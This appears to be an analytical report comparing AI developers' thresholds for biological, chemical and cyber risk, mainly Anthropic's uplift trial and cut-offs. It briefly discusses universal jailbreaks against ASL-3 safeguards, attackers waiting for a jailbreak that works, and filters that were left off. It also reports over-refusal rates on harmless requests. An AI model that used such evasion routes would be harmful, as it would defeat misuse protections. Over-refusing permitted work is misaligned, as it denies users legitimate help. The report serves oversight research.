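Because estimates of AI harm are uncertain, using a grid also loses less precision. Righetti's range for yearly deaths from AI-assisted bioterrorism, for example, is wider than the hundredfold range within a single cell, so an exact figure would imply more precision than the evidence supports. But marking only one cell would also hide the uncertainty, since an estimate that wide can span several colours. A developer could instead mark every cell its estimate reaches and classify the hazard by the worst of them.

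### What a tier must state for an outsider to check it

An outsider who wants to check a tier needs more than a capability and a colour. The developer would have to state:

- **The capability.** This includes the test, the passing score, the skill of the person using the model, and the computing budget.
- **The severity.** "More than 50 deaths" is a floor. A range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 deaths per attack, also shows how bad the developer expects the harm to be.
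- **The likelihood.** The developer should give a period and a baseline, and say whether the figure covers one model or all the models on the market. A range is enough.
- **The safeguards.** The developer should state how much misuse they may let through and how it measured this.
- **The safety margin.** Readers need to know how far below the line the developer starts to act, and which errors the margin allows for.
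- **The conditions that would change the tier.** Examples are a rise in the number of attacks or a new way around the safeguards.

An institute that repeats the capability test could also try to get past the safeguards, and experts could compare the company's judgements of severity and likelihood with past attacks and their own estimates. Under the EU code, the AI Office receives the unredacted framework and a report on each model that includes the risk modelling results and the assumptions about how people will use the model. Other readers depend on what the company publishes.

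Suppose a developer published the tier described at the beginning of this section, with its 2% added chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, and explained that it expects two attempts a year. A critic who expected 20 attempts could calculate that the model adds about 15 percentage points to the yearly chance, and ask for the developer's evidence that there would be only two. If the developer published neither figure, the critic could check only whether the model doubles a novice's chance of success.

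## Whether the risk model behind an uplift threshold can be reconstructed

Developers rarely publish the assumptions behind their capability thresholds, so a critic who wants to know how much risk a threshold allows has to infer them from policies and test results. The inferred assumptions may match the developer's, or they may only be the critic's guesses.

Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons is a good case to check because the company has published unusually detailed results. *Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's comparison of seven developers, lists only one trial of how much a model helps people plan such a weapon, and it is Anthropic's. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI, found that Anthropic had specified clear cut-offs for its individual tests, while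 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not.

### The trial and its cut-offs

An uplift trial compares how people do the same task with and without a model. Anthropic ran one on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, and described it in their system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. Working only on paper, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a rubric covering the key steps.

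Anthropic calculated uplift by dividing the average score of the people who had the model by the average score of the control group:

| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had an uplift of 1.53 when Deloitte applied the same rubric to it.

Anthropic reported that, according to its threat analysis, an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk at acceptable levels and an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. It did not explain how it derived these figures or how to treat a result between them. Anthropic repeated the results in a February 2026 risk report, but listed only 2.8 as the threshold.

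The higher cut-off, a fivefold uplift, is hard to make sense of because it may have been impossible to reach in this trial. Ho and Berg point out that five times the control group's 25% is 125%. If the rubric stops at 100%, the highest possible uplift was 4, so even perfect plans from everyone who used Claude would not have reached the level that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk. Anthropic did not publish the maximum score, so the rubric may have allowed more than 100%.

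Anthropic also expressed the higher cut-off as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term. Ho and Berg guess that it means the gain in score divided by the model group's score. A fivefold uplift would then give (5 − 1) / 5 = 0.8, which matches. But subtracting the control group's score from the model group's also gives 0.8 if the control group scores 20% and the model group scores 100%. An outsider can't tell which formula Anthropic used for one of the few numbers it published.

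### The decision to activate stronger safeguards

Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was within the range that Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger safeguards against misuse and theft, because the result was too close to the cut-off to rule out the need for them. Anthropic's announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, described this as a precaution that the company might reverse if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold. Sonnet 4 stayed under the ordinary safeguards, ASL-2.

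Other tests contributed to the decision. Biosecurity specialists who questioned Opus 4 noted substantially increased risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon. On one of two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.83, above the 0.8 that Anthropic treated as evidence of having reached the threshold. However, it did better than experts on only 17 of 33 knowledge questions, short of the cut-off of 27. A critic who infers a risk tolerance from the uplift trial alone is therefore using only part of the evidence behind the decision.

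In practice, Anthropic accepted ordinary safeguards at an uplift of 1.70 but not at 2.53, so the line for stronger safeguards fell somewhere between the two. These figures are approximate, since the Sonnet 4 trial used an earlier version of the model that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the one it released.

### How the number of participants moves the line

With groups this small, luck has a large effect on the result. Anthropic does not define the "±" in its scores. If it is the standard deviation of individual scores, and each group had nine people, a rough 95% range for Opus 4's true uplift is 1.8 to 3.6, which includes the cut-off.

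A developer could require 95% confidence that a model's true uplift is below 2.8 before clearing it. On the same assumptions, the upper limit is about 2.3 for Sonnet 4, which passes, and about 3.4 for Opus 4, which fails. These results match both of Anthropic's decisions, although the company does not describe any such calculation. Under this rule, a model would need a measured uplift of about 2.0 or less to pass.

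In a larger trial, with 100 people in each group and the same averages and spread, the upper limit for Opus 4 would fall to just under 2.8, and the model would pass. The developer could then release it with ordinary safeguards, even though the model would be just as helpful to an attacker and the cut-off would be the same. So if a critic infers a tolerance from which models passed, the result depends partly on how many people took part in the trial.

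The sample size probably did not determine the 2.8 cut-off. On these assumptions, a trial with nine people per group would usually detect an uplift of 1.7, so Anthropic could have chosen a lower one if it had only wanted the smallest detectable effect.

### Which inputs are stated, inferable or missing

The formula for added expected deaths, N × p × (u − 1) × b × S, contains most of the inputs a critic needs. The table marks each input as stated, inferable from Anthropic's other publications, or missing.

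| Input | What Anthropic has published | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker | Someone with a basic technical background, funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise | Stated |
| Attempts a year (N) | Remarks that such attacks have been rare | Missing |
| Baseline tools | Online resources as of 2023 | Stated |
| Chance of success without the model (p) | An average plan score of 25%, which is not a chance of success | Missing |
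| Uplift cut-offs (u) | 2.8 and 5, without the reasoning behind them | Stated |
| Link between plan scores and real attacks | A mention of a "probabilistic model" | Missing |
| Deaths per successful attack (S) | Comparisons with pandemics such as COVID-19 | Inferable, roughly |
| Misuse that gets past ordinary safeguards (b) | Well-known methods get around most models' refusals | Inferable, close to 100% |
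| Misuse that gets past ASL-3 safeguards (b) | An estimate of how often such methods would work | Inferable, 10–20% or less if attackers need long-term help |
| Acceptable risk | Phrases such as "acceptable levels" | Missing |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force when the company released Opus 4, defines the attacker. That attacker has up to a year, while a participant in the trial had two days. According to the policy, the threshold matters because the capability could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this sort of damage. The trial instead measured how much better each person's plan became.

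Anthropic wants to measure risk against a baseline of the world in 2023, but concedes that the comparison is hard to make in practice. The system card doesn't specify whether the control group's internet resources included AI tools released since then. If they did, the control group would have scored higher than people with 2023 tools, and the measured uplift would be too low.

Severity can be inferred only roughly. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic cited estimates that COVID-19 cost the world economy trillions of dollars and said it was prioritizing biological threats that could cause a pandemic. But the same threshold covers chemical weapons, and Anthropic expects that an attacker would need many smaller chemical attacks to cause comparable harm. A critic who uses a single value for S therefore has to choose between the harm from a pandemic and the smaller harm from one chemical attack.

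The strength of the ASL-3 safeguards depends on universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's protections across a whole subject. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known ones to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, and usually to make the model less capable. If an attacker's progress depends on how many days of help they get, b is at most 10–20%. Anthropic believes attackers would need guidance over weeks or months, but acknowledges that one session might be enough to produce a useful plan. In that case, a patient attacker could wait for a day when a jailbreak worked, and b for such attackers would be close to 100%.

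Published descriptions of safeguards can also be incomplete. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters central to ASL-3 did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in August 2026. An estimate of b based on the published safeguards before then would have left out those conversations.

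### Whether there is a hidden model to recover

Anthropic withheld some of the missing inputs. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company left out details of its threat models to avoid encouraging attempts at misuse. The system card also says that Anthropic's best estimates of how trial uplift translates into real uplift rely on a probabilistic model, which it has not published. This statement is better evidence of a hidden calculation than the wording of safety frameworks. The figure of 2.8 also looks more like the result of a calculation than a number someone picked, though this is only weak evidence.

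Other inputs appear to be missing because Anthropic didn't know them. The same document on ASL-3 lists the number of potential attackers, how long they would need access and how complex the process is as uncertainties Anthropic was still assessing. The 2025 policy says in a footnote that Anthropic was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for these weapons and relied on a confidential list of worrying capabilities. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) reports that its staff debated the size of the risk and even whether they could meaningfully estimate it.

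It therefore seems likely that Anthropic had a numerical model, but not one set of figures that the whole company believed. A critic could in principle recover the model's inputs, but "Anthropic's beliefs" would be harder to recover because its staff disagreed.

### From a plan on paper to a real attack

A score of 63% on a rubric does not mean that an attack has a 63% chance of success. Anthropic reports that every participant, including those who used Opus 4, made critical failures. If a critical failure is a mistake that would stop an attack, none of the plans would have worked as written. The success rate would then be zero in every group, and uplift, calculated as a ratio of success rates, would be undefined.

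Anthropic doesn't define a critical failure, so this interpretation may be too strict. It added in its September post that people with the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical failures than the control group. An attacker with a year could also find and correct mistakes that a participant missed in two days.

The trial also left out the physical work. Anthropic says a written exercise cannot capture practical laboratory skill, access to materials or persistence, and calls such trials substantially weaker proxies for real situations. It used similar cut-offs anyway, to be cautious. This suggests that 2.8 and 5 originally described real-world uplift, and that Anthropic then applied them to written plans.

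Treating a model's uplift on plans as its uplift on real attacks is cautious only if the model helps more with plans than with attacks. Suppose an attack needs both a good plan and successful laboratory work. A model that multiplies the chance of a good plan by 2.8 and the chance of success in the laboratory by 2 multiplies the overall chance by 5.6. If the model only improves parts of the plan that would not have caused an attack to fail, the real uplift could be close to 1.

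The evidence on laboratory work is thin. In a 2024 Anthropic pilot, eight people did basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic found no evidence of uplift, partly because everyone did surprisingly well, and took this as a sign that practical skill may be less of a barrier than many people think. If that is right, p, the chance of success without a model, is higher than they assume, and a model can multiply it by less. But the pilot was small and the procedures were simple. In 2025 Anthropic was co-sponsoring a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum.

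Researchers outside the company have made similar criticisms. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that the theoretical models of how AI adds to biological risk were uncertain, and recommended analysing the whole chain of steps needed to develop and deploy a harmful agent. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) noted that unreliable biological data, differences between settings and the role of practical skill made it hard to quantify uplift and set credible baselines. Ho and Berg add that laboratory trials could overstate the danger if they gave participants equipment that a real attacker would struggle to obtain, and understate it if participants had less time and motivation than an attacker would.

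Ho and Berg still think that Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3, because existing tests made it plausible that models could help amateurs make biological weapons, even though they did not provide strong evidence of it. This argument for acting under uncertainty does not require a risk model.

### What the cut-off implies with borrowed numbers

A critic can fill some of the gaps with Righetti's estimate of the risk without AI help, which is 2,000 expected deaths a year, with a 90% range from 146 to 35,000. This estimate replaces N × p × S in the formula. The value of b is close to 100%, because models below the threshold have only ordinary safeguards.

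The critic must also decide how much real-world uplift a trial uplift of 2.8 implies. The table below uses 2.8 and two invented alternatives. The first, 1.2, represents a case where better plans rarely lead to successful attacks, and the second, 6, a case where the model also helps a great deal with the later steps.

| Real uplift when trial uplift is 2.8 | Low estimate of risk without AI | Central estimate | High estimate |
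|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 30 added deaths a year | 400 | 7,000 |
| 2.8 | 260 | 3,600 | 63,000 |
| 6 | 730 | 10,000 | 175,000 |

The implied tolerance ranges from about 30 to 175,000 expected deaths a year, a factor of about 6,000. The extremes require unlikely combinations of inputs, but the middle row alone spans a factor of 240. The critic supplied nearly all the inputs other than the 2.8 uplift figure, which came from Anthropic.

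Righetti's estimates are also narrower than Anthropic's threshold. They cover only attacks in which one person or a very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus, while the threshold also covers chemical weapons and larger groups. Anthropic cited his report in February 2026 as preliminary evidence that AI could make attacks materially more likely. It had already published its cut-offs, so the citation isn't evidence that they came from his numbers.

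Anthropic's verbal descriptions of the risk barely narrow the range. In the February report, it wrote that models under ordinary safeguards contribute little catastrophic risk. One of those models, Sonnet 4, had an uplift of 1.70. If that uplift carried over to real attacks, Righetti's central estimate would give 1,400 added deaths a year. Few people would call that little, but on the same figures the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 0.15% to about 0.26%, which many people would call very low. Anthropic could have described the risk this way because it accepts this much risk or because it believes the true figure is far smaller.

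### A risk model with published inputs

Righetti's report shows what a critic can do when the inputs are public. He estimates that about 89,000 people could engineer a suitable virus today and avoid being stopped, and that 981,000 could if AI crossed his capability threshold. That is an 11-fold increase, but the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people would lack a doctorate in laboratory biology and he assumes they are much less likely to attempt an attack. He puts the share who would try in a given year at about 0.3 per million for people with such doctorates and at 0.06 per million or less for everyone else.

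The same change in AI therefore has an uplift of 11 if uplift refers to the number of capable people and 7 if it refers to the risk. Anthropic's 2.8 could refer to either of these or to each attacker's chance of success, and it isn't clear from its published documents which is meant. Righetti also assumes that AI would double the share of less qualified people who try. A reader who disagrees can change that number in Righetti's public calculator to see the effect on the result.

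Another difference is that Righetti's threshold requires both satisfactory attack plans and success in the laboratory, while Anthropic's trial resembles only the part about plans.

Righetti published his inputs, but he relied heavily on judgement, so they may be wrong. His report supplies the risk model that Anthropic's threshold lacks, but it doesn't include a risk tolerance, the level of risk that someone accepts.

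The risk model behind Karnofsky's 2024 sketch of tripwire capabilities can be partly reconstructed, because the sketch gives a figure for the damage but not for its likelihood. If his "nontrivial likelihood" of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion means 1%, the expected damage is at least $1 billion. If it means 0.1%, the expected damage is at least $100 million. These estimates differ only tenfold because the reader has to guess one input instead of several.

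### Which gaps a developer could close

Fear of helping attackers explains only some of what Anthropic left out. Ho and Berg argue that revealing the range of possible scores would not be dangerous. Defining raw uplift and explaining the "±" would not be dangerous either. Righetti published assumed attack rates and death tolls without instructions for making anything, so a developer could probably do the same. Secrecy is easier to justify for the detailed rubric, because it might show attackers which steps matter most.

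Anthropic shares its complete capability assessment with its outside testing partners, so they may be able to check some of the reasoning that the public cannot. The system card doesn't say whether they also see the probabilistic model.

Since 2025, the thresholds have become harder to reconstruct in one respect. By February 2026, Anthropic had stopped running the uplift trial on its most capable models and kept it for weaker ones whose status was in doubt. For Claude Opus 4.6, it reported the score of Opus 4, an older and weaker model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the phrase "significantly help" but states that the company cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

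In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it was acting as though its models had crossed a threshold for significantly helping people seeking chemical or biological weapons, according to a news report on Webull. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about that month's risk report, describes the report's account of these weapons as less formal than its account of AI systems acting against human intentions.

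## Whether developers' thresholds for the same hazard accept different levels of risk

Working out the risk implied by a single threshold is hard because a critic has to supply most of the inputs. Estimates for Anthropic's uplift cut-off ranged from about 30 to 175,000 expected deaths a year. Comparing two developers' thresholds seems easier because both developers face the same attackers and pathogens, so the quantities that nobody can estimate might cancel out.

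### How to compare two thresholds

Suppose developer A adds safeguards once a model multiplies a novice's chance of making a weapon by 1.5, and developer B waits until the model multiplies it by 3. Any model that crosses B's threshold has already crossed A's. Just below its own threshold, each developer accepts N × p × S × (u − 1) expected deaths a year, so:

B's accepted risk ÷ A's accepted risk = (3 − 1) ÷ (1.5 − 1) = 4

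B accepts four times as much risk as A, whatever the true values of N, p and S.

But a developer's tolerance depends on what it believes. If A estimates N × p × S at 200, it accepts up to 100 deaths a year. If B estimates it at 20, it thinks it is accepting only 40, so B has the later threshold but tolerates less risk. Comparing the thresholds therefore shows only that either B tolerates more risk than A or B's estimate of N × p × S is at most a quarter of A's. Informed people could easily disagree by that much, given how wide Righetti's range is for the risk without AI.

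The developers' safeguards may also differ. Suppose A's let through half of all misuse and B's let through 5%, and both developers put N × p × S at 200:

| Uplift of the model (u) | Added deaths a year under A's policy | Added deaths a year under B's policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (below both thresholds) | 80 | 80 |
| 2 (above A's only) | 100 | 200 |
| 6 (above both) | 500 | 50 |

Developer A allows less harm than developer B from a moderately capable model, but ten times as much from a very capable one. A's earlier threshold would make its policy stricter overall only if its safeguards were at least as good as B's.

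No real policy states a value for u, so an outsider has to order the thresholds by their wording. If every model that fits B's description also fits A's, a model will reach A's threshold before B's or at the same time. This comparison works when the descriptions differ in only one respect, or when every difference makes the same threshold easier to reach.

### The wording for biological weapons

The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, and the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The xAI row includes only the two relevant figures from its 2025 framework.

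| Threshold | Who gets help | Baseline | Outcome | Severity floor | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background | None in the threshold | They make or obtain a weapon and use it | "Catastrophic damages", no figure | At least the current ASL-3 protections |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Best AI models of 2023 | The model replaces a world-leading specialist | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | ASL-3 or stronger, over more kinds of use |
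| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools of 2021 | They create a known threat | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Security and misuse safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | Tools of 2021, under OpenAI's general criteria | A highly dangerous new threat, or fully automated production | As for High | Halt development until suitable safeguards are specified |
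| Google, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | More expected harm at "severe" scale | "Severe", no figure | Security level 2+ and a safety case before public release |
| Meta, high risk | Small groups of low or moderate skill, or skilled groups | No general-purpose AI | Known or novel weapons | "Catastrophic", no figure | Enough to bring risk down to "moderate or lower" |
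| xAI | – | – | – | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions |

Meta's and OpenAI's thresholds are the easiest pair to rank by the risk they accept. Meta rates a model high risk if it could substantially contribute to any of several scenarios. In one, small groups of low or moderate skill succeed at complex chemical or biological work, which is close to OpenAI's High threshold. In another, a well-resourced group of highly skilled people produces a known high-impact agent. A model that helped only trained virologists make a known pathogen would cross Meta's threshold but not OpenAI's High, which covers "meaningful" help to novices. It would reach OpenAI's Critical only if it could do the whole job without human intervention. Models should therefore reach Meta's threshold no later than OpenAI's, provided that "substantially contribute" and "meaningful"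 describe similar amounts of help, but neither company has said how much help it means.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for known weapons concern help given to nearly the same people. OpenAI's threshold requires help with creating a threat, while Anthropic's requires help with creating or obtaining a weapon and also with using it. A model that could guide a novice through production but not through releasing the agent would cross only OpenAI's threshold. Anthropic's threshold also requires serious potential for catastrophic damage. Both differences suggest that models reach OpenAI's threshold first, unless Anthropic means less by "significantly help" than OpenAI means by "meaningful".

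Even two versions of the same company's threshold for novel weapons are hard to rank by the risk they accept. In February 2026, Anthropic set the threshold at models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make weapons with potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. In the current version, the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19, but the model must replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates would otherwise have to recruit. A model that replaces such a specialist for a weapon about as bad as COVID-19 crosses only the new threshold, while one that considerably helps a team make something far worse, without replacing the specialist, crosses only the old one. Anthropic (2026) said it made the change in May to "better track the threat model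 of concern". By that explanation, the company had changed its view of how an attack would happen, and its tolerance for risk may have stayed the same.

Google's threshold requires a risk estimate. A model reaches the threshold if its help to actors with low or medium resources results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm depends on how many people try and how often they succeed, so Google's staff must estimate both before they can decide whether a model has reached the threshold. If they think attacks are rare, they could clear a model that another company would flag on the same test results, even if both companies tolerated the same level of risk.

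### What the baselines change

OpenAI measures uplift against a 2021 baseline and Anthropic against a 2023 baseline, and ChatGPT was released between the two. Suppose a team has a 1% chance of success with the tools of 2021, a 1.5% chance with the best AI models of 2023, and a 2.4% chance with a new model. The new model multiplies the chance of success by 2.4 against the 2021 baseline and by 1.6 against the 2023 baseline. If both companies added safeguards when a model at least doubled the chance of success, OpenAI would add them and Anthropic would not.

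The later baseline includes any help the 2023 models gave. Anthropic applies this baseline only to novel weapons, where those models were least useful. They plausibly gave little help with designing such weapons, so the practical difference between the two baselines may be small.

A developer can also offset its baseline with its choice of cut-off. In this example, a doubling over the tools of 2021 and a 33% increase over the models of 2023 both put the threshold at a 2% chance of success:

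1% × 2 = 1.5% × 1.33 = 2%

A baseline therefore reveals something about tolerance only alongside the amount of uplift, which all these thresholds leave in words.

Google and Meta exclude AI from the baseline but don't fix a year, so their baselines can change as search engines, laboratory kits and other tools improve. OpenAI's baseline stays in 2021. If gene synthesis became much cheaper, for instance, a novice without AI would do better in 2027 than in 2021. Measured uplift would then fall under Google's and Meta's definitions but stay the same under OpenAI's.

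### What the severity floors change

A severity floor determines which attacks count, so with a lower floor more attacks count and models should reach the threshold earlier. A model might greatly help people carry out chemical attacks that kill about 200, but give no help with anything larger. Those attacks would exceed xAI's floor of 100 deaths but fall short of the thousands killed or gravely injured in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

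OpenAI also has a second, lower floor of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in its governance document. OpenAI wrote that document to meet legal requirements, and notes in it that the Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk". Inferring OpenAI's tolerance from the floor would therefore give two answers, and the lower one matches a figure in California's law.

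Anthropic handles the same law differently. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with statutory definitions in separate documents. Its policy may therefore appear more tolerant of lesser harms than the company is, since a company can handle those harms under other rules. Anthropic says that its usage policy covers some of them.

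In April 2026 Google added a lower "tracked" level to its framework, for models that create a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe" harm. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the change, notes that this level closely resembles the critical one because both concern actors with low to medium resources. The main difference is the size of the harm, but Google gives no figure for "significant" or "severe". Both levels require an assessment of residual risk before public release, but only the critical level requires a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable.

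### Safeguards and rivals' models

Developers with the same threshold can still accept different levels of risk, because each decides whether its safeguards are good enough, and rivals' models can affect that decision. If a rival has already released an equally capable model without safeguards, a developer that considers marginal risk could release its own model without them too, while one that considers the absolute risk from its own model could not.

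The companies have different rules for this situation:

- Google counts the other models on the market when it judges residual risk. If a rival's public model has reached the same level with weaker protections, Google considers its own release less likely to add materially to the risk. It may also accept weaker security for its model weights.
- OpenAI also allows itself to relax, but promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and to share information that shows this. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the promise, while doubting that OpenAI would keep it.
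- Anthropic requires explicit approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in governing the company, when this kind of argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. It has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms.

Anthropic further complicates the comparison by separating the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. For novel weapons, the industry recommendation would probably mean the fourth level of a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic's own plan is protection at least as strong as ASL-3, plus policy recommendations for governments. At the same stage, OpenAI would halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic therefore looks cautious next to OpenAI if judged by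 its industry recommendation, but much less so if judged by its own plan.

Meta gives one of the few numerical standards, as an illustration. A model would have to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the requests in BioTIER, a test that includes information useful for biological weapons, and at least 40% when the tester uses typical methods of getting round safeguards. xAI's limit corresponds to at least 95%, but on a different set of questions, so the gap does not show that xAI is stricter.

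### The wording for cyberattacks

The policies differ even on whether to have a threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI has two, High and Critical, worded almost exactly like Tiers 2 and 3 of its governance document. High covers models that remove bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating them, and Critical covers models that can attack well-defended systems largely on their own. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, as High.

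Google has a single critical level, again defined by added expected harm at severe scale. It recommends the same security level as for biological weapons and argues that stricter security would not be worth the harm to innovation, because defenders could use automation too and society could adapt. Google openly states a belief about b and S here, which an outsider could dispute.

Meta describes three outcomes: cheaper attacks on organisations with typical defences, automated discovery of flaws that would take human experts a month or more to find, and large-scale fraud, which OpenAI's thresholds do not include. A model can also meet Meta's threshold by making an attack significantly cheaper or faster for human attackers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises OpenAI's High level for requiring "automating", because AI might help human hackers enormously before it could replace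 them. On that reading, models should reach Meta's threshold before OpenAI's.

Meta's screening test is also easy to trigger. If a model solves at least 75% of the simple hacking puzzles in any category, with ten attempts at each, Meta provisionally rates it high risk and blocks the release until harder tests are complete. A model with only a 13% chance of solving each puzzle on a single attempt would pass that mark:

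1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

To keep the high rating, the model must do something much harder, such as completing an attack on a simulated corporate network without setting off an alarm.

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. The ordering method would equate this with a threshold that no model can reach, and so would wrongly imply that Anthropic tolerates unlimited cyber risk. A company without such a threshold can still restrict cyber misuse through its usage policy or the training of its models.

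### What SaferAI's scores measure

In its December 2025 assessment, SaferAI graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how companies identify risks, analyse and evaluate them, treat them, and govern the process. Overall scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

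These scores do not rank companies by how much risk they accept. A company could score well on the tolerance criteria by stating, with a documented process, that it accepts 10,000 expected deaths a year, while a company that refused to release anything dangerous could score badly. None of the twelve had stated a tolerance with both a probability and a severity, so outsiders have to infer much of the risk each accepts. If every company published such a tolerance, most of the ordering exercise would be unnecessary. Anthropic, Google and Meta have revised their frameworks since the assessment, so their 2025 scores may no longer describe the current documents.

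### Whether conduct matches the wording

If thresholds reflect tolerances, companies with earlier thresholds should also act earlier when they have similar models. In the first comparison, Anthropic acted earlier, although its wording suggests a later threshold. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI recalls that in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it set out how it was strengthening its own safeguards. The gap was only a few weeks and the companies' models were not identical, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that "significantly" and "meaningful" are too vague to show which company's threshold is earlier.

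Meta and Google allow a sharper comparison. Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 under its updated framework (Fortune, 2026). Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), published on 9 July, rates the successor as high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, the same rating Meta gave the original. A week later Helen King, a vice president at Google DeepMind, told Axios (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026) that Google's models had not yet reached the company's critical level.

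Meta had run many of the same tests on its own model and its competitors'. The table gives some of the results as percentages. Meta left Claude out of the biology capability tests because it refused too many questions.

| Test | Muse Spark 1.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (VCT) | 52.0 | 44.6 | 52.1 | – |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 88.0 | 88.9 | 78.2 | – |
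| Use of biological design tools | 55.2 | 62.4 | 67.4 | – |
| Refusals or safe answers, BioTIER | 97.7 | 57.7 | 69.2 | 94.9 |
| Refusals or safe answers, chemical agents | 99.8 | 96.8 | 97.0 | 96.4 |

Muse Spark 1.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are about equally capable on these tests, with Google's model behind on virology and ahead on design tools. Meta concluded that its model had crossed its threshold for biological weapons, while Google concluded that its models had not. Google may tolerate more risk, or it may believe that this level of ability leads to less harm. The two companies also set different burdens of proof. Meta designed its tests to validate "the absence of risk", so a doubtful result leads to further testing, and its threshold applies to a model that "could" contribute to an attack. Google's threshold requires added harm at severe scale. Google also has an early-warning mark, which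 a model could pass without reaching the critical level.

The refusal results fit Google's judgement that its model is below the threshold, since that gives it less reason to block questions. On BioTIER, Gemini let through 42.3% of requests, about 18 times Muse Spark's 2.3%. Gemini and GPT-5.5 would both fail Meta's illustrative requirement of 80%. But OpenAI had been strengthening its biology safeguards for a year by then, and GPT-5.5 still scored closer to Gemini than to Claude. All four models refused at least 96% of the requests about chemical agents. The companies seem to agree on what is clearly forbidden and to differ on biology questions with both legitimate and harmful uses.

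These figures measure only part of b. Meta tested its competitors through their public interfaces, which may not reveal account monitoring, bans or identity checks. Meta also chose the tests and has an interest in looking safer than its competitors.

Although OpenAI has a High threshold for cyberattacks and Anthropic has none, their models gave harmful help at nearly the same rate on Meta's private test of misuse in conversation. Testers got harmful help from GPT-5.5 in 39.1% of cases and from Claude Opus 4.8 in 42.5%, compared with 2.8% for Muse Spark 1.1. Muse Spark 1.1 was also the weakest attacker of the three, scoring 0.5% on CyScenarioBench, one of the harder hacking tests, while Claude scored 16.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 26.0%. Meta still could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 was high risk before safeguards.

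### Explanations other than tolerance

Meta comes out as the most cautious of the four in most of these comparisons, but its products may explain this as well as its tolerance for risk does. In the same cyber test, Muse Spark refused 5.7% of harmless requests, compared with 2.2% for Claude, 1.3% for GPT-5.5 and 0.1% for Gemini. Such refusals probably do less harm to a company whose model mainly serves social media users than to one whose customers include professional programmers, security firms and laboratories. Meta's threshold for fraud has a similar explanation, since scammers look for victims on the kind of platforms Meta runs.

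Two companies may also use similar wording because one borrowed it from the other, in which case the similarity is weak evidence that they accept the same risk. OpenAI acknowledges that its criteria for choosing which dangers to track drew partly on Meta's earlier framework. The two lists of criteria are almost identical, except that OpenAI also requires a danger to be measurable.

The law explains at least one difference, OpenAI's two severity floors. Outsiders can only guess whether lawyers also influenced the vaguer terms, such as Google's undefined "severe". Whether its risk tolerance is high or low, a company has a legal reason to avoid figures, because a court or regulator could hold it to them.

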